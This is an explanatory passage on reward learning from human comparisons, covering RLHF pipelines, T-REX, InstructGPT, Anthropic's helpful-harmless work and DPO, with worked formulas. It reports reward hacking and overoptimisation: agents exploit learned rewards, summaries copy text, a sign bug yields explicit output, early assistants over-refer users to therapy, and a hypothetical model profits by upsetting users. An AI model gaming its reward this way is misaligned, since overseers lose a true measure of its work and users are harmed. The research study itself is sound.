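Comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward, because adding the same constant to every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount and leaves every prediction unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the rewards to average zero, and they also rescaled them to a standard size. They covered the on-screen score and hid the endings of games and other episodes from the agent, because both would have revealed something about the task. With visible endings, an agent that earns a small positive reward at every step learns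 to stay alive without any human feedback.

### Results on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. They also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these *synthetic* answers, agents did slightly better than those trained with the true reward. The researchers thought this was because the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually led to success, and so guided the policy earlier. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as a synthetic answer and equally useful.

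The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal in most of them. With synthetic answers, 3,300 comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the true reward in Pong and in BeamRider, a shooting game, but synthetic answers never matched it in Breakout and Space Invaders. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of this game are confusing. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

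Human comparisons sometimes trained an agent better than the true reward did. In Enduro, a racing game, a player exploring at random rarely passes another car, so the true reward gives little guidance. The contractors favoured any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers scored higher than one trained on the true reward with the same algorithm. On the four-legged ant, human answers worked better than synthetic ones because the researchers had asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

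The method was meant for tasks that have no reward function, and the researchers trained three such behaviours themselves. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. There was no obvious way to write a reward function for a backflip, and no person could have demonstrated one with that body. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, a car in Enduro learned to keep level with the other cars for much of the time, though changes in the background confused it. Video is the only evidence that the training succeeded, although a backflip is easy to recognise on video.

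Human time no longer cost far more than computing. An Atari run took about a day on a rented machine and cost around $25. Some 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human time, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. The $36 was for non-experts judging two-second clips, and judgements that require expertise or careful reading would cost much more.

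### Why the comparisons have to continue

An *ablation* removes one part of a method to find out what it contributes. In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, a simple table tennis game, some of the agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. These agents played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

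The early comparisons captured only part of the goal. A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so the first clips presumably showed many lost points and few winning shots. From these, the reward model could learn that missing is bad, but not that winning a point is better than another safe return. Once the agent never missed, it played endless rallies, which had hardly appeared in the earlier clips, and people were no longer comparing new ones. When people keep comparing clips throughout training, they see these rallies and can rank them below won points.

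Even a good reward model can fail if people stop correcting it. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful training runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. This did not work significantly better than learning the reward and policy together on any of their nine games, although the frozen model had learned from all the comparisons before the new agents started training. It worked much worse on three games, where the new agents found loopholes in the reward model. Their predicted reward rose dramatically while their true score collapsed, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

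Finn and colleagues' pouring reward had also worked poorly for new cup positions, because a learned reward is reliable only for behaviour like that in its training data. Nothing keeps a new policy close to that data. Comparisons help because a person can judge whatever the new policy does, whereas a fixed set of demonstrations contains nothing about behaviour the demonstrator never tried.

### What a ranking adds to poor demonstrations

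Comparisons can also make bad demonstrations useful. Most IRL methods infer a reward that makes the demonstrator appear nearly optimal. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which instead infers a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

Suppose three beginners play Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and break 5, 15 and 30 bricks. A method that matches their average would aim for about 17. But if someone ranks the three games from worst to best, a reward for each broken brick fits the ranking, and it gives a higher score still to a game with 200 broken bricks. The ranking also rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any set of unranked demonstrations. A zero reward gives both games in every comparison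 an equal chance of being preferred, so any reward that orders the demonstrations correctly fits better.

T-REX uses the same Bradley–Terry loss. In the Atari experiments, it received 12 demonstrations, which form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. To get more training data, the program cut random stretches of 50 to 100 screens from the games, usually making 6,000 pairs, and labelled the stretch from the better game as better. This label is sometimes wrong, because a good game can include poor play. The program also started the stretch from the better game at the same point as the other stretch or later. This avoided comparing the end of a poor game with the opening of a good one, but it favoured rewards that grow as a game goes on. After this, the program needed no further human input, and it never needed a record of which buttons the demonstrators had pressed.

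The demonstrators were reinforcement learning programs that Brown and colleagues had stopped at various points in their training. For the main results, the true game scores supplied the ranking. In a second version, six online workers judged each pair of videos and the most common answer counted. The comparison with GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, uses only demonstrations from the best of the 12 programs:

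| Game | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 356 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 0.3 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 0.3 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 0 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
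| Space Invaders | 600 | 370 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four of them. With the workers' ranking, it still beat the best demonstration in five. These results are somewhat better than the method's typical performance, because each is the best of three training runs.

A high score did not always mean that T-REX had learned the game's goal. There is good evidence that it had in Breakout, where the reward model's predictions followed the true score well beyond the best demonstration and depended mostly on the bricks that were left. In Q*bert, the predictions were poor for play better than the demonstrations, and the agent got its huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy over the edge, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. In Pong, T-REX learned to prefer longer games,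 much as Christiano and colleagues' agents had when the comparisons stopped early.

T-REX also failed when the demonstrations showed too little of what success requires. Brown and colleagues trained it on games played by human novices. In Video Pinball it scored 20,000, compared with 4,210 for the best novice. But in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to find a way through a maze of rooms, it scored zero, while the best novice scored 2,600. On a simulated robot called HalfCheetah, the best demonstration in the worst set covered a distance of 12.5. T-REX covered 46.9, and a robot trained on the true reward covered 199. On another simulated robot, Ant, the better set of demonstrations reached 54.6 and T-REX reached only 7.3.

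Sometimes no person has to rank the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues also ranked the robot demonstrations in the order the learning program produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. The results were comparable on most of the tasks. A robot could therefore learn from watching a beginner practise, as long as the beginner is improving.

Knowledge from outside the demonstrations makes such improvement possible. Brown and colleagues mention an earlier method that was guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator, but someone had to specify in advance which features were good and which were bad. A ranking supplies similar knowledge without anyone having to name the features. The smoker who usually accepts a cigarette might still rank the evenings when he refused above the others. His ranking would correct the sign of the reward IRL inferred from his actions, provided he doesn't make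 the same mistake when ranking the evenings.

### Demonstrations and comparisons together

Comparisons also have weaknesses, and demonstrations can make up for some of them. A person choosing between clips provides only a few hundred bits of information per hour. More seriously, she can compare only what the agent does. In Montezuma's Revenge, an untrained agent almost never reaches anything of value, so every clip looks equally useless and the agent learns nothing from her choices.

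Ibarz and colleagues therefore first trained the policy to imitate a few games played by an expert, then improved it with comparisons. In some experiments they also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the expert with clips of the early agent and marking the expert's as better. They tested the method on nine Atari games, mostly with synthetic answers, using about 1,100 to 6,800 comparisons.

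Even about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Adding demonstrations to comparisons typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which both require a lot of exploration, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the fewest comparisons did better than one with six times as many comparisons and no demonstrations.

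The combined method clearly surpassed the expert in two games, scoring 19 in Pong, where the expert averaged −8, and 1,200 in Enduro, where the expert averaged 641. It usually fell far short in games that the expert played well. In Hero, a maze game, it scored 35,000 against the expert's 71,000, and in Seaquest it scored 500 against 74,000. The same algorithm with the true reward reached 106,000 in Hero and 12,400 in Seaquest, so much of the loss came from the learned reward. Demonstrations could also hold the agent back, as in Enduro, where the expert played poorly and agents did better without them.

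T-REX learned from much worse demonstrations than the runs that Brown and colleagues measured it against, and it used 66 comparisons instead of 3,400. It still scored higher in three of the seven games that both teams tried: Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest. But the figure of 66 is misleadingly small, because each of those comparisons covered a whole game instead of two seconds of play.

When Ibarz and colleagues replaced the synthetic answers with answers from human contractors, the results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of the human answers were wrong, but these errors did noticeable damage only in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also worsened the results by trying to help the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared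 more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent was sometimes better off dropping the ball on purpose to get an easy hit when play restarted.

The contractors in Enduro had similarly helped their agent by rewarding progress. But Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem implies that such extra reward is safe in every environment only if the agent loses it when it goes back, and separate choices between short clips don't ensure this. An agent that drops the ball to earn another easy hit is collecting reward repeatedly for the same progress, as the looping bicycle did in 1998.

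## How did comparisons become the standard for language models?

Ibarz and colleagues trained their game-playing agents first by imitation and then with comparisons. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic developed a similar method for text, which became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models from that work are now several generations old, so the figures below don't describe current practice.

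In *pretraining*, developers train a language model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The model can then write fluent sentences before anyone judges its work, so people have plenty worth comparing. Game-playing agents lacked this advantage, since an untrained agent in Montezuma's Revenge did nothing worth comparing.

### Five thousand choices, and a model that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters. They gave it two kinds of task: continuing a passage from a book in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and summarising news articles or posts from the discussion site Reddit.

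For each passage, a paid worker saw four responses and picked the best. Reading a passage takes time, so offering four responses instead of two gets more information from each reading. The Bradley–Terry model extends to four options, with the probability of picking each one proportional to the exponential of its score. The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but even good workers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model's responses changed. The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a single number, so it could already process English before it was trained on the workers' choices.

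The style tasks needed only 5,000 choices. Workers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's for 88% of passages in the happy style and 86% in the descriptive style. In the happy style, they also preferred the trained model's continuations 77% of the time over those of a model trained using an automatic scorer, which had learned to tell positive product reviews from negative ones.

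The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 choices, the model learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but they liked the simpler method of copying the text's first three sentences slightly better.

Ziegler and colleagues told workers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. They checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the model trained on comparisons, and found that 26 and 29 of them made only claims that the text supported. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. Workers could also judge quickly by checking for copied sentences, and the researchers suspected that some did. The comparisons had conveyed the workers'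 criterion well, but the researchers concluded that it differed from the quality they had in mind.

### Better judgements, better summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again on Reddit posts and put much more effort into guiding and checking their labellers (the people who judge or write training examples). They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their choices against the researchers' own. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The team collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches.

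"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" gave several reasons for not relying on imitation alone. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. It also teaches the model to imitate poor summaries along with good ones.

A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the post authors' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated such summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons did better still. Some of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but after the researchers corrected for length, labellers still preferred its summaries to the post authors' about 65% of the time.

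This is good evidence that comparisons improved the summaries, but not that comparisons are a better use of people's time than demonstrations. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so they never tested how well imitation would have worked with the same effort. Reddit users had also written their summaries for other readers, not as models of good summarising.

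### The three-stage pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to almost any written request. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, and called the result InstructGPT. Most of the *prompts*, or requests, came from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors supplied the example answers and rankings:

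| Stage | What people supply | What training does | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Teaches the language model to reproduce them | 13,000 |
| 2. Reward model | Rankings of four to nine of the model's answers | Teaches a second network to score answers | 33,000 |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | Prompts only | Teaches the language model to score well | 31,000 |

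A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so one labeller produces between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. These comparisons overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, so they processed all the comparisons for a prompt in one step.

In the third stage, the language model writes an answer to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to raise the score. PPO limits how far each update can change the language model. Developers can repeat the second and third stages with comparisons of the newest model's answers, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had been through only the first stage.

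Demonstrations therefore remained in use, but for a different purpose. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model to imitate the contractors' example answers, whereas an IRL program would have looked for a reward that explains why the contractors wrote them. Imitation gives the model a reasonable starting policy, so that it produces answers worth ranking, and the labellers' rankings then determine what counts as better.

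The demonstrations also had a small use in setting the zero point of the reward, which comparisons leave undetermined. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The model could then score above zero by writing answers that labellers would prefer to the demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues had already included the Reddit authors' summaries among those their labellers compared. A labeller could therefore rank a demonstration below a machine's summary, which contradicts the common IRL assumption that the demonstrator is nearly optimal.

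### The penalty for drifting

The third stage does not maximise the reward model's score alone. From Ziegler and colleagues onwards, researchers subtracted a penalty when the policy moved away from the model it started from. For a prompt x and a response y, the full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training, and π₀ is the starting model, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made a response 1,000 times as likely as it was under the starting model. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so with β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.35. If the reward model scores the response at 2.0, the penalty lowers its reward to 1.65. The average of this logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler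 divergence between the policy and the starting model.

The main purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's responses similar to those that people compared, because the reward model is reliable only for such responses. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty enough, the policy overoptimised the reward model and the summaries got worse. The penalty also preserves variety, because a policy that always gave its highest-scoring response would have to move far from the starting model.

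In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because workers judged only whether the text was happy or vivid. Without the penalty, a model trained on the automatic scorer wrote strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

A programming error showed how well the penalty preserved fluency. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty in a way that kept the text close to ordinary language. Workers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model was now rewarded for low ratings, so while the researchers slept, it learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

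Even with the penalty, reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Strengthening the penalty lowered the reward and never fully reversed the decline. Ouyang and colleagues had more success mixing in some of the original next-token training, which reduced the declines on every test but did not always eliminate them.

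### A small model against a large one

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

Comparisons explain only part of the improvement over GPT-3, which had been trained on neither demonstrations nor comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues' intermediate models suggest that each step helped. Labellers liked GPT-3 more with a well-designed prompt, more again after it was trained to imitate demonstrations, and most after training on comparisons. The summary experiment separates the effect of comparisons from that of imitation more clearly, because its larger model had already been trained to imitate human writing.

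The people who judged InstructGPT had also supplied its training data, so it might have learned their particular tastes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had supplied none. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, although its members came from the same hiring companies and judged by the researchers' criteria.

The gain was also cheap compared with building a larger model. Ouyang and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second:

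| Training for the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, with some pretraining mixed in | 60 |

Reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, close to the factor of ten estimated earlier for an adversarial IRL method. OpenAI accepted this computation because it was less than 2% of what pretraining used and brought an improvement that users could see. IRL had offered no comparable improvement over imitation.

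### Conversations and fresh comparisons

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that the first stage could shape the starting policy with far fewer examples. Working at Anthropic with a 52-billion-parameter model, they replaced supervised fine-tuning on written answers with *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave as if a few example conversations always came before the user's message.

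The comparisons came from open-ended conversations. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two replies and chose the more helpful one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The team collected about 162,000 comparisons in three sets:

- The first set, from the starting model, had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.
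- For the second set, an early reward model picked the best of several replies, usually 16, before a crowdworker saw them. It had 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harm.
- The third set had 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness, all involving models already trained with RLHF. The team updated these models and their reward models roughly every week for about five weeks.

Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh comparisons helped by training two policies on equal amounts of helpfulness data. One used only comparisons from the starting model, and the other used an even mixture of all three sets. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Christiano and colleagues had already found that fresh comparisons helped in Pong.

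Bai and colleagues gave the drift penalty a weight of only 0.001 and thought it might be "wholly unnecessary". The divergence from the starting model was typically below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. A difference of 0.1 points moves a predicted preference from 50% to about 52.5%. Fresh comparisons reduce the need for a penalty because they extend the range of responses on which the reward model is reliable. But Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores.

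Asking crowdworkers to choose the more harmful reply was a mistake. Their choices taught the reward model what to avoid, but little about how to answer a harmful request well. Early policies responded to almost any sensitive message with exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. The team partly corrected this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and recommended that others ask people to choose the better reply. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) used AI feedback to train for harmlessness, but still used human comparisons to train its initial helpful models.

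### How often the judges agreed

The four projects measured agreement in different ways, so their figures are only roughly comparable:

| Project | Human choices | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | Researchers and workers | 38–46% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | Researchers and labellers | 77% | 50% |
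| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Labellers with each other | 73% | 50% |
| Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 comparisons | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 50% |

People disagree about which of two answers is better because many pairs are close in quality, or one answer is better in one respect and worse in another. Careless labellers were not the main cause, since even the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

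Labels with 73% agreement are noisy. Suppose one answer in every pair is better and each labeller independently picks it with the same probability p. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.73 when p is about 0.84. Each would choose the worse answer 16% of the time, whereas Ibarz and colleagues' contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their comparisons of video clips. Some of that 16% would be differences of opinion, which a single score cannot represent.

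Reward models can still learn from comparisons that contain random errors, because the errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time, so most of what the models had learned applied to both groups.

### Removing the separate reward model

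The full pipeline is hard to run because it needs several large networks and the policy has to generate new responses throughout the third stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons. The method, known as DPO, has the same objective as the third stage, including the drift penalty, but uses algebra to avoid reinforcement learning.

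The derivation starts from the policy that the third stage is looking for. For any reward r, the policy with the highest average reward after the penalty is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the maximum entropy formula from the taxi study, except that each response starts with its probability under π₀ instead of an equal chance. Ziegler and colleagues had already used the formula to estimate how far their training fell short of the optimum.

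Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

This expression for r also shows why π* is optimal. If we put it into the penalised objective, the average for any policy π becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π = π*.

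Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a real language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for two responses to the same prompt. For responses A and B it therefore cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log [π*(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log [π*(B|x) / π₀(B|x)].

DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π* and uses this difference in the Bradley–Terry loss. If a labeller preferred A, the loss is

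−ln P, where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β log [π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] + β log [π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)])).

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made A 100 times as likely as it was under the starting model, and B a tenth as likely. The ratio of A's probability to B's has grown by a factor of 1,000, whose natural logarithm is about 6.9, so the difference in reward is 0.1 × 6.9 = 0.69 and P is about 0.67. Further training on this comparison makes A more likely and B less likely. The adjustment is proportional to 1 − P, as it is when training a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate.

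Removing Z(x) loses nothing important, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a change can put any reward into DPO's form. The policy therefore contains a reward function, which anyone can calculate by comparing the policy's probabilities with those of the starting model.

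DPO removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the sampling of new responses during training. Training is then close to supervised fine-tuning, but with a good and a bad answer for each prompt. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, rated DPO's summaries above the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared summaries from the two methods, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. The trained models had at most 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4's ratings varied with the wording of its instructions.

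DPO keeps most of the pipeline's assumptions. It assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, or a similar model for rankings. It also needs a starting model that produces responses like those in the comparisons, so supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. When Rafailov and colleagues had no such model for a dialogue task, they trained one to imitate the preferred answers.

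In its basic form, DPO also uses a fixed set of comparisons. InstructGPT could train on 31,000 prompts without ranked answers because its reward model could score whatever it wrote. DPO learns only from prompts with judged answers, and nobody judges the new kinds of answer that the policy favours as training proceeds. Rafailov and colleagues left open how overoptimisation would appear in DPO and whether its policies would generalise as well as those trained with an explicit reward model. In an early test on news articles, DPO trained on Reddit posts did better than PPO.

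Other researchers soon relaxed the remaining assumptions. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes two of the resulting methods. Identity policy optimisation (IPO) fits the policy to people's pairwise choices without assuming that a reward model underlies them. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) only needs each answer to be labelled desirable or undesirable, so people don't have to compare answers.

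## Which of the old problems do comparisons solve, and which do they keep?

Fitting a reward model to comparisons means inferring what people want from choices they have made, which comes close to the definition of IRL. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put both methods into one formula. They treat every piece of evidence about a reward r as a Boltzmann-rational choice of one option c from a set C:

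P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in C. If C holds two clips, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If C holds every trajectory the person could have produced, it is the model that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi drivers. The formula covers other behaviour too. Someone who switches a robot off chooses stopping here over whatever the robot was about to do, so the robot can infer that its plan was worse than doing nothing.

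By this standard, RLHF is IRL with a different set of options. Christiano and colleagues likewise described their method as a special case of cooperative IRL. Sun and van der Schaar review language-model alignment in terms of IRL, but their table of problem settings separates IRL, which learns from a record of behaviour, from preference-based methods such as RLHF and DPO, which learn from stated preferences. The label matters little, but replacing demonstrations with comparisons changes the evidence these methods learn from.

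In a comparison, the program shows the person both options, so there is no doubt about which one she turned down. IRL has to assume which options she considered, and the assumption may be wrong. For example, a driver who has never heard of a side street did not reject it. But a demonstrator chooses from a huge set of options that nobody has to list, so one demonstration can rule out more reward functions than one comparison. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. If a person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, and both end at the goal, the robot learns to avoid the rug but learns nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug also shows that the goal is worth reaching, because the person could have gone elsewhere. Whoever picks the pairs for comparison therefore has to think of everything worth asking about.

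With comparisons, the person also judges answers instead of doing the task herself. She doesn't need to be good at the task, but she gets less feedback on her mistakes. A driver who picks a bad route gets stuck in traffic, whereas someone who picks the worse of two answers usually never finds out.

### What comparisons reveal

In theory, comparisons can remove nearly all the ambiguity that demonstrations leave. Skalse and colleagues considered a person who compares clips of behaviour of any length and makes errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With unlimited comparisons, her answers determine the reward for every possible step. The odds that she prefers one clip to another determine the difference in their total rewards. If one clip is a single step and the other is empty, that difference is the reward for the step.

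The three rewards for the driver at s0 show how much this adds. R1 rewards only arrival at the goal, R2 is R1 with potential shaping, and R3 contains the bonus that makes a machine circle once the new road opens. Even if the driver were Boltzmann-rational, we could not tell R1 from R2 by watching the driver's behaviour. We can tell them apart if a person compares a clip of the move from s0 to s1 with a clip of staying at s0. Under R1 both clips are worth nothing, so she picks each half the time. Under R2 or R3 the move is worth 4.5 points, and she picks it 99% of the time. A second comparison, between staying at s1 and staying at s0, separates R2 from R3, because she picks s1 38% of the time under R2 and half the time under R3.

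A judge can also compare outcomes that nobody can choose. The ferry passenger decided only whether to board, so her behaviour could not reveal which bank she preferred. But someone can show her one trip that lands on the north bank and another that lands on the south, and ask which is better. Her answers determine how the learned reward should rank the two banks. Her behaviour had left that ranking open, which is why the reward failed when the company improved its steering.

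Comparing only whole trajectories from a starting state gives a weaker result. Skalse and colleagues proved that the answers fix the reward for reachable moves up to potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential. These comparisons can't distinguish R1 from R2, but they still rule out R3. A driver who goes to s1 and waits there forever earns 0 points under R1 and R2, and 4.5 points under R3.

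All of this depends on the person's errors. A judge who always picks the better outcome reveals only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. Gambling is right if the win is worth 11 and wrong if it is worth 9. A judge who makes no errors prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so these comparisons can't show whether to gamble.

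Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would occasionally choose safety over winning by mistake, and the frequency of these mistakes would show how much the win is worth to her. But she would make this mistake only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Nobody asks the same question that often, and one careless click in every twenty would hide the difference. Skalse and colleagues note that their results depend very heavily on the exact form of the noise.

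Practice also departs from the theorem because the two clips in a pair usually have the same length, so comparing them doesn't fix the reward's zero point. Adding 2 points per step to R1 makes completing the trip worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 points and waiting at s0 forever worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so a machine trained on this reward never reaches the goal. A perfect driver's trip to the goal would have ruled out those extra points, so here the learner gets less information from comparisons than from behaviour.

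Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why so many researchers make every task run for a fixed time. Their stopgap lets clips run past the end of the task, where each further step earns no reward. Without it, the standard model performed catastrophically in their experiments on small grids.

### A free constant for every prompt

For a language model, the labeller usually compares two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, which is also why DPO could drop Z(x). The constant doesn't matter when the policy only chooses among responses to one prompt, but it means that scores for different prompts can't be compared. If a poem scores 2.0 and a piece of legal advice scores 1.0, we can't conclude from the comparisons that the poem is the better piece of work.

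The constants could teach a model bad behavior in long conversations. Each new prompt contains the conversation so far, including the model's own replies, so the model partly controls which prompt it gets next. Suppose a developer trained it on the sum of its scores over the whole conversation, and prompts from upset users had a constant 3 points higher. The model could then score higher by upsetting people, much as the driver scores higher by circling under R3. Developers of the early RLHF assistants avoided this by treating each reply as a separate task and ignoring later turns.

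### The inner loop disappears

Comparisons reduce the computation needed to fit a reward, because the program no longer has to find the best policy for each version of the reward. This reduction depends on the assumption that people judge each clip only by the total reward inside it, but they seem to consider other things too.

In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no points so far and the second has lost some for the scrape, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the first clip.

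### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, the amount by which the actions in a clip fall short of the best available. Write V*(s) for the value of state s when the agent acts optimally from then on, and Q*(s, a) for the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. Then

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

summed over the steps in the clip, and the chance of preferring clip A to clip B is

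1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(B) − regret(A)])).

Suppose a person whose reward is R1 compares the driver's two options at s0. Going to s1 is the best action, so its regret is 0. Staying means being at s0 one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead of 9, so its regret is 0.9. She therefore prefers "go" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9)) ≈ 0.71. Neither clip contains any reward, so the true gap between them is 0, but the standard model can fit her answers only by giving "go" 0.9 points more than "stay".

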